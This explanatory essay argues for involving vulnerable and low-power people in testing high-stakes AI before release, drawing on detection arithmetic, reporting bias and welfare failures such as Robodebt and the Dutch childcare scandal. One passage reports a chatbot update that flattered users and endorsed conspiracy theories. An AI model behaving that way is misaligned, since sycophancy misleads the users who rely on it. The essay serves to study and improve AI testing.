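# Involving vulnerable and low-power people in testing high-stakes AI before deployment

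## Who tests high-stakes AI before release, and who is missing

Governments, hospitals and companies use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit payment, which asylum claim deserves a closer look and which patient a doctor sees first. Such a system is high-stakes if its errors can deprive a person of income, liberty, legal status, health or safety. Organisations normally test these systems before relying on them. Pre-deployment testing covers every check made before a system has real consequences for people, as well as limited live trials before full launch. Engineers, data analysts and security specialists do most of this work, and the people affected by the decisions seldom take part.

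New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, wait weeks for their first payment, so someone whose rent is due may ask for an advance. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of fraud in these requests before DWP pays them. DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment*. That is about £570 each. At this volume, an error that affected one request in a hundred would affect 14,000 people.

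If the model gives her request a high score, a member of staff reviews it while she waits. A department spokesperson said in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that "real people always make the final call". The department also said, in an October written answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The member of parliament had also asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, such as race or disability, but the department gave no rates because it denied the premise of the question.

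The claimant can see that her money is late, and she can send in more documents or complain. To dispute the score, she would have to know that it existed and what it was based on, and even a watchdog can have trouble telling her this. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, looked into worries that the model used nationality or ethnic origin as a risk factor. Officials met the IMA's staff, but the information was classified, so the IMA could not publish the details (IMA, 2026).

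Some earlier claimants fared worse. *Risky business*, by the welfare-rights adviser Stevens, describes people who lost their benefit for months after the department marked them as a high fraud risk. One member of parliament had heard from 29 such constituents, who had been given hardly any explanation. The department has since stopped suspending payments automatically. Big Issue reported in January 2024 that a senior official had told a committee the department changed course "in the light of feedback from claimants and elected representatives". Claimants therefore had information the department needed, but it reached the department after the payments had stopped.

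A right to contest decisions would not have closed that gap. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on algorithmic decisions, discusses an Australian welfare-debt scheme in which some people overturned their debts at a tribunal, but many others never contested theirs and the system kept running. The paper therefore treats contestation as "the last line of defence" and puts more weight on preventing the harm. Prevention requires testing, and the department is testing again. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported the trial of a model that picks existing claims for review, with staff still making the decisions.

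### Users, decision subjects and vulnerability

The caseworker who opens the high-scoring request is the system's user. The claimant is its decision subject, someone the system helps make decisions about, whether or not she uses it. A patient who types symptoms into a triage chatbot is both. But a team that tests a fraud score only with its users will meet only the department's employees.

A low-power person is a user or decision subject who has little practical ability to notice, contest or escape an error because they lack money, language, status, health or time. For example, a model might mistakenly delay advances to two people by three weeks. One is an accountant between jobs, with savings and a sister who practises law. The other has no savings, reads English slowly and fears that a complaint will count against her, so she, unlike the accountant, may lose her home over the same mistake.

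Research ethics traditionally listed vulnerable groups and attached special rules to them. The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed analysing vulnerability in layers instead, each tied to a particular risk in a particular setting. In her example, which *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* recounts, a woman is vulnerable because she lives in a country that restricts reproductive rights, not because she is a woman, and she is more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) builds on Luna and on Gilson, who objected that calling a group vulnerable locates the problem in its members' bodies or identities rather than in the relations that expose them. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing large online platforms, likewise ties vulnerability to dependence under unequal power and rejects the idea that it is an inherent deficit.

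European lawmakers used both approaches in the EU AI Act. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, 2024) explains that Article 5 bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which is close to a list of groups. Article 7, on adding systems to the high-risk category, is based on imbalance of power and whether people are in a vulnerable position towards the organisation using the system. The articles probably differ because a ban has to be predictable. *Recital 58* applies the second approach to benefit claimants, who are "typically dependent on those benefits and services" and so in a weak position towards the authority that pays them. The Act does not bind a British department, but the same reasoning applies to the woman waiting for her advance.

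Group membership is still a useful clue to where the risks lie, but it is not enough on its own for choosing testers. A team that needs to hear from migrants and invites one who is fluent in the local language, salaried and legally secure will miss most of the layers of vulnerability that migrants can face.

### Five kinds of test

Developers and agencies use five main kinds of test, listed here in order of how close they come to real decisions about people. A project may skip several of them.

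A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or past cases with known answers, together with a score for how many the system gets right. For a chatbot, the set consists of prompts; for a risk model, it might be old requests whose outcomes staff have recorded. Engineers can run it without anyone else taking part. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the "tester" in this kind of exercise as the pre-defined set of prompts. Decision subjects appear only as rows of data. A benchmark is built to find errors on tasks that its makers thought to include and knew how to mark. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes conventional benchmarks' poor handling of the human and social side of deployment as a systemic weakness.

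With a statistical bias test, analysts ask whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. A common measure is the false positive rate. In fraud detection a false positive is an honest person whom the system wrongly flags, and the rate is

false positive rate = honest people flagged ÷ all honest people.

In an invented example, a model flags 400 of 10,000 honest applicants born in the country (4%) and 40 of 500 honest applicants born abroad (8%), so honest applicants born abroad are twice as likely to be flagged. Calculating these rates requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to and who was honest, and the data on both are often incomplete. The calculation also does not show how much the gap matters. In its fairness assessment of the advances model, which was already in use, DWP considered the statistics alongside other factors, including the size of the fraud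 problem, the safeguards and the delay for people whose requests the model refers, to judge whether the model was a reasonable and proportionate control. DWP makes that judgement itself, though a claimant would know better than an analyst how a fortnight without money affects someone.

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its faults. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, traces the practice from military planning through computer security and says that security engineers inside the company have traditionally done it. In their view, it works best when everyone can agree that something is a flaw, as when a chatbot reveals a hidden credit card number, and poorly for contested qualities such as fairness. The security background also affects what counts as a threat. For *Red Teaming LLMs as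 Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets. Reviewing earlier research, they note that the field usually imagines a malicious actor trying to break the system, which pushes aside everyday harms such as misgendering or the marginalising of dialects, and that the views of affected communities are "often absent or tokenized". A red team that thinks this way would try to get a fraudulent request past the advances model's score, and could easily never test the case of an honest woman with a high score. Participatory red-teaming, in which people the system may harm act as the testers, is an attempt to correct this.

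In a usability test, people attempt realistic tasks with the system while observers record where they fail, such as by misreading a question, not finding a button, or trusting an answer they should not. The participants are normally current or likely users. Some programmes, such as the Citizen User Testing Groups described in People Powered's *Testing the AI*, pay members of the community that a tool will serve. NIST runs a related exercise called field testing, and its instructions show how much the tester's role shapes the result. Red-teamers had to make a travel-planning chatbot state false travel information with confidence, while field testers had to plan a trip they might want to take and then rate the help they got. For a risk score, the obvious participants are the caseworkers who see it on their screens, since claimants never do. However, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive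 AI*, which addresses commercial developers, advises recruiting people whom a product is likely to affect even if they will never use it directly.

The last test is the live pilot, a limited trial on real cases with real consequences for the people in them. Amsterdam ran one with a model that screened welfare applications. A pilot can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, such as caseworkers who defer to the model's score or a backlog that makes a short check long. Decision subjects take part, but mostly as cases. Agency staff run the trial and choose what to record, so a consequence that nobody asks about may go unrecorded. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines informed consent to real-world testing as a "freely given, specific, unambiguous and voluntary" expression of willingness, but someone who urgently needs a welfare payment probably cannot consent that freely.

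### From supplying data to stopping a release

"Involving" people can mean very different things, and four degrees are worth keeping apart.

People can be involved in four degrees. At the lowest, they supply data. The claimant's old request helps to train or check the model, perhaps without her knowledge. At the second, an official asks what they think but can ignore the answer. At the third, they test the system by working with it or its outputs, trying to make it go wrong and reporting what happened. At the highest, they can delay or stop a release. This requires a release gate, which is a condition that must be met before a system may go into use, and some say over whether it has been met.

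Scholars of participation have drawn similar scales. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes projects that consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) has three levels, from consultation under "narrow, highly controlled conditions" to citizens' juries that help to set the agenda. Neither scale treats testing as a separate step. It should be one, because a tester may find a serious fault but have no say in what follows, or may have little freedom to look for faults. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, mentions a participant whose only task was to cover a quarter of a keyword list that someone else had drawn up.

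Most participation seems to give people little influence. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI design projects described as participatory. Participants helped shape the user interface in all 80, but they had input into the model itself, such as its features or the threshold at which it acts, in only eight. For a benefit claimant, the threshold matters far more than the interface. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects, and no project let participants rule out AI as the solution. These are design projects from computing venues, published by 2023, so they provide little direct evidence about testing inside a welfare agency. Because they set out to be participatory, ordinary practice is unlikely to give participants more influence.

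The researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed mostly blamed time, money and management. One admitted often using "participatory" to mean two hours, but argued that this was still better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, and they have a point, because a token session can use up people's time and goodwill and let an organisation claim consent it never had. Consulting people for appearance's sake while giving them no influence on the outcome is usually called participation washing. Two hours may be enough to find a misleading question on a form, but it doesn't give anyone a say over the launch.

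### Affected people and those who stand in for them

Often a proxy takes part in the test instead of a decision subject, such as a clinician speaking for patients, a caseworker for claimants, or a charity for asylum seekers. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing children, actors playing patients, and company employees who shared a background with the group they represented. They also found user researchers who relayed messages between engineers and participants, and one interviewee who worked on algorithms "hardly got to talk to them at all".

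There are decent reasons to use stand-ins for the people affected. Children may have no legal standing to take part in decisions, and sick or frightened people may have more pressing things to do. Some stand-ins also know things that no single affected person could. For example, a charity adviser who has handled twenty delayed payments can see a pattern that none of the claimants could see alone.

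But every stand-in has a partial view, and the gaps are fairly predictable. Advisers meet only the people who seek advice, and clinicians meet only the patients who reach the clinic. A caseworker knows the file but works for the agency, and may be one of the users whose habits the test should examine. An employee who grew up poor has lived experience of poverty but now has a salary and may never have claimed the benefit at issue. Delgado and colleagues warn against assuming that one member of a group can speak for the rest, especially on questions of fairness.

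Software can also stand in for people. Some projects in their survey trained a model on participants' choices and let it vote in their place. The participants' priorities shifted while they were giving their answers, and one researcher likened the work to "trying to hit a moving target". A newer substitute is the simulated user, a language model prompted to play a person in a test. It is cheap and can run without breaks, which makes it attractive for thousands of trial conversations. However, it doesn't face a real claimant's financial pressures, and only a comparison with real claimants can show whether it has trouble in the same places they do.

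## Why a test can miss failures that fall on a few people

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office is about to launch an automated claim system that rejects any claim without a utility bill as proof of address. People with no fixed address make up 5% of claimants. Most of them can get a bill through a relative or a hostel, but a fifth have nothing the system will accept, so the failure affects one claimant in a hundred. Whether the office finds it before launch depends partly on how many people it invites to the test, but much more on who those people are.

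### The chance that a panel meets the failure

Let s be the affected group's share of the testers and p the failure rate within the group. A randomly drawn tester belongs to the group with probability s and, if she does, meets the failure with probability p. Her chance of meeting it is therefore sp, and her chance of missing it is 1 − sp. If the testers' experiences are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − sp)^n. What remains is the chance that at least one tester meets it:

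chance of revealing the failure = 1 − (1 − sp)^n.

With thirty claimants drawn at random, s is 0.05, p is 0.2 and the chance of finding the failure is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. About a fifth of such panels would include nobody without a fixed address, and most of the others would include only one or two. If the office instead invites fifteen people who all lack a fixed address, s is 1 and the chance rises to 1 − 0.8^15, or 96.5%. The office would need about 333 randomly drawn claimants to reach the same chance. If the panel leaves the group out, s is zero and the chance is zero, however many people take part.

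Usability researchers have long used almost the same formula. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies of computer and telephone interfaces. Their version has a single number in place of sp, the chance that an average tester reveals an average problem. That number averaged 0.31, which implies that five testers find about 84% of problems, and five became a popular panel size. In the claim system the number is only 0.01, so five random testers would have about a 5% chance of finding the failure.

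Results also vary considerably between panels. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 users and drew random sets of five from them. Some sets found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* argues that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how individuals differ, and that it holds only for simple counts of problems, which ignore severity.

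The formula also assumes that anyone who encounters a failure notices and reports it. The tester has to experience the problem and the observer has to realise that she did, which Nielsen and Landauer treat as separate steps. A tester who thinks the rejected claim is her own fault may say nothing. If observers learn of only half of the encounters, the fifteen testers' chance of revealing the failure falls from 96.5% to 79%. If the office gives its testers made-up identities that include a utility bill, none of them will encounter the failure.

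Recruitment can easily produce testers whose results aren't independent. If all fifteen come from one hostel whose staff supply proof of address, for example, none of them will have trouble providing it. In the extreme case, where testers are so alike that either all of them meet the failure or none does, fifteen testers have the same 20% chance of revealing it as one.

### What a clean result leaves open

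Suppose that fifteen people without a fixed address try the system and nothing goes wrong. The true failure rate in the group could still be quite high. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. For fifteen people, (1 − p)^15 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. A limit below 5% takes 59 clean sessions, and a limit below 1% takes 299. Fifteen people per user group is a common minimum in American guidance on testing medical devices.

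Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless. For samples above 30, it gives the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the event rate at roughly 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the rule also applies to subgroups, which matters for mixed panels. If thirty random claimants test a system without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate among all claimants is about 10%. But if only two of the thirty had no fixed address, the limit for that group is 78%, so the test provides very little evidence about the people most at risk.

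### Why complaints do not fill the gap

Complaints after launch can reveal failures that a test missed when those failures are widespread and easy to see. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter users and endorse conspiracy theories. Users of all kinds posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The researchers point out that many serious flaws affect only a small share of users and do not make popular posts.

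When groups differ in how often they complain, the record can even point the wrong way. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 100 |
| Share contested | 40% | 5% |
| Complaints recorded | 20 | 5 |

Group B suffers twice as many errors as Group A but files a quarter as many complaints. A manager who sees only the complaint counts would conclude that the system serves B better, and might spend the repair budget on A.

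The ranking flips whenever the gap in contesting is larger than the gap in errors. Here A contests eight times as readily, while B has only twice the errors. Real gaps in contesting are often smaller. Studies of American health insurance offer a fairly close parallel, though they are not about AI. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) found that insurers refused 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports later work by the same team, which found that low-income patients and their doctors were also less likely to challenge a refusal. *Rationing by Inconvenience* (Yaver, 2024), a survey of 1,340 American adults, also found that poorer patients were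 less likely to appeal, but the difference was modest. According to a summary published by SSN, a network of scholars, a patient earning $25,000 was nine percentage points less likely to appeal than one earning $100,000. A gap of that size would usually hide part of a twofold difference in errors without reversing it.

Some studies have found larger gaps in reporting. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) found that some neighbourhoods in New York and Chicago reported faults such as fallen trees three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster where residents were richer, whiter and more often college-educated. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical condition and found that the neighbourhoods that under-reported heating and hot-water problems had more unemployment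 and more people with limited English. The evidence closest to AI comes from property tax. *Fairness Drift* (2026) found that appeals against an assessor's algorithmic valuations, and the reductions owners won, rose steeply with the value of the home. But the appeals did not cancel out the algorithm's gains in fairness.

Most people who could contest a decision do not, whichever group they belong to. In Britain, JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* reported that only 46% of one set of benefit claimants appealed, although 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people. It reported that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refused requests for advance approval, and that insurers at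 least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. People with strong cases are probably more inclined to appeal, so the uncontested refusals may have been mistaken less often, but some of them surely were mistaken. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, people who had not appealed said that they were unsure of their right to, did not know whom to contact or doubted that it would help.

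Statisticians can sometimes correct for unequal reporting. Liu and colleagues did this using duplicate reports. Once someone had reported a fallen tree, they knew it was there, so they could use the number of further reports before the city responded to measure how readily people in that street report problems. This method will not work for most benefit decisions, because each wrong decision affects only one person and so produces no duplicate reports.

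Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer another method, which compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. If the first is at least β times the second, and the group reports harm at most b times as readily as the average person, then its risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. In the table, A has half the people and 80% of the complaints, so β is 1.6. An analyst who assumed that b was 1.25, as the researchers do in an illustration, would conclude that A's risk was at least 1.28 times the average. In fact, A contests 2.4 times as readily as the two groups combined, and using that figure for b gives 0.67, A's true relative risk. The method works if the analyst knows how reporting differs between groups, but the analyst cannot learn this from the complaints alone.

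### What a tester can notice and what only data can show

Some failures are obvious to the person they affect. A claimant can say that a letter is confusing, or that the system requires a document she cannot possibly have. She may be the only one who can report the problem, because the office's database would record her rejected claim as "no proof of address supplied", and an analyst would probably assume the mistake was hers.

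A participant cannot, however, detect unequal error rates from her own result alone. The invented fraud model from the previous section wrongly flags 4% of honest applicants born in the country and 8% of those born abroad. An honest applicant who is flagged cannot tell whether she would have been cleared had she been born elsewhere. Adding more participants to a test session barely helps. If the office ran the model on fifteen honest applicants from each group, those born abroad would receive more flags only about half the time. In the remaining trials, the groups would tie or those born in the country would receive more. An analyst with thousands of records could see the gap easily, provided the records show who was honest and where they were born.

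Detecting many failures takes both individual reports and pooled data. Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Doctors noticed heart inflammation in individual patients, but only a later analysis of pooled reports showed that the raised risk was largely confined to younger men. Testers of a benefits system could do what those doctors did. If a tester says that the form has no way to enter irregular wages, analysts have a reason to compare error rates for people with irregular wages, a group they may not have thought to define. But if no tester objects during a session, that is not evidence that the error rates are equal.

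### Knowledge that comes from social position

The formula distinguishes testers only by whether they belong to the group. According to standpoint theory, people in a weak position also know things others do not. If so, they can contribute more than an extra chance of hitting a fault. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed the theory from Marx's idea that workers can see features of an economy that its owners overlook.

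The argument is that what people learn depends on what they have to deal with, and that unequal power gives them different things to deal with. A claimant has to understand the office's rules to get paid, and she also knows what it takes to follow them with no printer and a phone that is out of credit. The official has to know the rules but can do the job for years without learning what it takes to follow them in those conditions. So the claimant is likely to know about obstacles and consequences that the official has never had reason to consider. Harding concluded that research should start from the lives of people at the margins, because this raises questions that would otherwise go unasked.

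Disadvantaged people can still be wrong, and they may not understand the whole system. A claimant may not even know that a risk score exists. Most defenders of the theory therefore say that people achieve a standpoint, often by comparing experiences, and do not gain one automatically by being poor or a migrant. Earlier research that Dai, Raji and colleagues discuss offers some support for this. Participants who examined algorithms were unsure whether what they saw counted as harm, especially when they did not know how others had fared. This is a reason to let testers talk to one another as well as to an observer.

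People often object, correctly, that no participant speaks for a whole group. Homeless claimants include young people on friends' sofas, families in hostels and men who sleep in their cars, and they may want different things from a benefits office. How much this matters depends on what the office asks of its testers. One person can show that a failure exists, for example by pointing out that the system rejects anyone without a utility bill, which an engineer can confirm in a minute. But the office would need to hear from more people to learn how common the failure is or whether the group would accept a proposed remedy.

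The objection also applies to the search for failures, since the detection formula works the same way within a group. Suppose that people who sleep in their cars make up a tenth of claimants without a fixed address, and that a second fault affects half of them. Fifteen testers drawn at random from all claimants without a fixed address would have only a 54% chance of revealing it.

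## Welfare systems that failed after launch: inquiries, court cases and audits

The arithmetic of small panels applies to undiscovered faults. In some well-documented welfare failures, officials went ahead even though they had already found the fault or colleagues had warned them about it. Four systems together show both patterns. Australia's Robodebt scheme and South Africa's checks on applicants for an emergency grant applied fairly simple rules automatically. The Dutch tax authority and the city of Rotterdam used algorithms that scored people for their risk of fraud.

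### Robodebt

Australia pays income support fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned that fortnight. In 2014 and 2015, officials at the Department of Human Services (DHS) designed an automated process to find people who had under-reported their earnings and recover the overpayments. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's earnings for the whole year from tax records, spread them evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that their own figures were right, and demanded repayment if they could not.

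Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in all, and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
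|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | 13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | 500 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$300 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$200 |

She owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of A$2,600 over 13 fortnights, and a 10% penalty brings the bill to A$2,860. The calculation would be correct for someone who actually earned A$500 every fortnight. Averaging therefore goes wrong for people with irregular work, including many people on income support.

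A casual worker could have pointed this out from a single example like the one above. She could also have said that she no longer had payslips from five years earlier, which is how far back the reviews went. But according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials gave remarkably little thought to how the scheme would affect recipients.

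Even without hearing from claimants, however, the department had signs that something was wrong. In 2014 an assistant director at DHS had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders", according to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. A director shared her reservations but felt time pressure to push the proposal forward. That November the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports. A former DSS director told the inquiry that the advice was "black and white", according to SBS. The submission that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

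DHS then ran a live pilot, which exposed the fault. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, dates the pilot's start to April 2015. According to the inquiry's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the results meant that 60% of the interventions planned at full scale would raise debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging. DHS expanded the scheme regardless. The inquiry found that the people in charge measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and did not ask whether the scheme should go ahead.

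By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism. In January 2017 a long-serving benefits worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts and that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied. DHS paused the scheme that month, but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled DSS staff who were preparing the Cabinet submission. It judged both cases to be serious corrupt conduct on the balance of probabilities, but considered the admissible evidence too weak for a prosecution.

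Tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the Robodebt scheme continued. Victoria Legal Aid's *Beyond Robodebt* describes some people who gave up contesting their debts even with a lawyer's help. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the method were unlawful. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed that they owed it money.

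Public criticism of the Robodebt scheme achieved little. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the department carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so four in five came after the fault was public knowledge.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority introduced an algorithm in 2013 to flag childcare benefit claims that might be incorrect or fraudulent. Amnesty International said in announcing its report *Xenophobic Machines* that the system used nationality as a risk factor and gave people without Dutch nationality higher scores. A civil servant had to review each flagged claim by hand, but had no information about why its score was high. The authority suspended the families' benefits and pursued the families for repayment under harsh recovery rules.

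The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, of fraud. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or broke up under the strain. Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer for years. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, about eight years after the algorithm came into use.

The algorithm also adjusted itself over time, which Amnesty describes as a discriminatory loop. As an invented example of how such a loop can form, suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents apply, and that 5% of the claims in each group contain a mistake. Because of the initial risk scores, staff check 100 Dutch claims and 400 non-Dutch claims, and find 5 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on the number of mistakes found per applicant will rate non-Dutch parents as four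 times as risky and flag even more of them for checking. Dividing the mistakes by the number of claims checked gives the correct rate of 5% for both groups.

Like other unequal error rates, the loop would be invisible to an individual parent, but an analyst could easily find it in the existing records or by having staff check a random sample of claims. Statistical testing was therefore the right way to detect this part of the failure.

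The use of nationality was much easier to find, because the system's designers had chosen it and anyone who saw the list of inputs could have objected. The authority could also have learned from a short usability test with its own reviewers that a high score without a reason gave them nothing to check. Parents would have known best what happens to a family when its childcare money stops, though the authority could have foreseen much of that too.

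It is less clear whether the authority would have acted on their objections. According to Amnesty, the authority had to show that the system was efficient, which gave it a perverse incentive to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true. An organisation in that position can easily take a complaint about harsh treatment as a sign that the system is working.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

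Rotterdam, with initial help from the consulting firm Accenture, developed a model to estimate which welfare recipients were likely to commit fraud. Global Voices' *If on welfare, better learn Dutch and be a man* summarises an investigation into the model by the newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Follow The Money. The inputs included age, sex, marital status and language skills. They also included the length of a person's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city, whether they played sports and how well they could persuade others. The model would rate a multilingual mother in her twenties or thirties as a fraud risk whatever her past behaviour, and would give her a worse score if she seemed shy to the social worker.

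A high score could lead to an investigation and the loss of benefits. Recipients did not know whether the city had put them on its list, or why. Kersing's 2026 study of Rotterdam's welfare system, *The Digital Welfare State*, cites earlier research that found benefit recipients are neither told about data projects that use their records nor invited to help develop them.

The details came out because Rotterdam agreed to share the outline of its algorithm with the journalists and accidentally sent them the training data too. The journalists could then reconstruct the scores and see how they varied with personal characteristics. The city's own analysts had the same material from the start and could have run the model on existing records to compare how often it flagged men and women, or fluent and less fluent Dutch speakers. Global Voices mentions no such check, but its article is a short summary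 of other journalists' work and may have left one out.

Recipients might have spotted the strangest inputs. A woman who sees that the form records how persuasive a caseworker found her can explain that she was nervous that day and that her Dutch gets worse when she is nervous. But she cannot tell how much the caseworker's impression adds to her score, or whether men with the same answers score lower. Of the four systems, this one had the central failure that most clearly called for statistical testing.

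Testimony that recipients gave to a Rotterdam council committee in December 2021 shows the same division between knowing what an investigation is like and only suspecting that data lies behind it. Kersing quotes a Mrs Ceylan, who described three municipal employees searching people's homes down to the laundry basket. She added, "Who knows what they're doing digitally," and asked that citizens be able to see all the information the city held about them.

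Experts considered Rotterdam's fraud model only marginally better than choosing recipients at random. A random draw would have found nearly as much fraud and spread the investigations evenly. Some Dutch commentators defended fraud algorithms because a biased system can still catch fraudsters, but that argument is weak in Rotterdam's case.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people whom the pandemic had left without support. It now pays R370 a month, less than half of the official food poverty line. In April 2022 new regulations restricted applications to an online form. To check each applicant's means, the social security agency, SASSA, automatically searched government databases, such as those of the tax service and the unemployment insurance fund, for signs of income. It also asked the applicant's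 bank how much money had come in that month. According to the High Court judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the agency treated every deposit as income and relied on the bank check if the two methods disagreed.

A woman with no income could lose the grant for a month if her brother sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, who has no bank account. The bank check would count the R700 as the woman's income, putting her over the monthly limit of R624. She could appeal, but the regulations barred her from submitting anything she had not included with her original application, so she could not use the pharmacy receipt as evidence.

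Applicants could have predicted this without seeing any code, because many of them share a bank account or hold money for a relative. They could also have said that people without smartphones or a reliable connection would struggle to apply online. The government argued that these people could borrow a phone from a friend, a relative or their chief, but the judge did not accept this as an answer.

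Officials also had good evidence of the faults. In October 2021, six months before the new regulations, the research unit SALDRU reported that the unemployment data were one to two years old. This suggested that the checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million of 13 million people. The estimate was part of the case against the government, but both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. SASSA itself had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports. The judge found it "incomprehensible" that officials kept using databases they knew were inaccurate, and concluded that the purpose was to reduce the number of grant recipients.

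The government argued that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, and that no other method could show people's means as reliably. It also estimated that ignoring gifts and loans would raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. The fraud argument has some force. A quick, fully digital launch was reasonable in May 2020, when the alternative may have been to pay nobody for months. But by 2022 the government had had two years to learn who was missing out, and it made the checks more decisive.

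The scale of the harm is hard to measure. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a decline of this kind to the new digital process, but the automated checks can account for only part of the drop because the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 in April.

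In January 2025 the High Court held several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the database and bank checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, one judge questioned requiring people too poor to buy a phone to apply online, and the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, and a permanent income support policy is on hold until the court rules.

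The organisations that brought the case told the appeal judges that the database checks had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). If both figures are roughly right, an official who used successful appeals to measure the system's errors would have missed most of them.

### Hidden failures and ignored warnings

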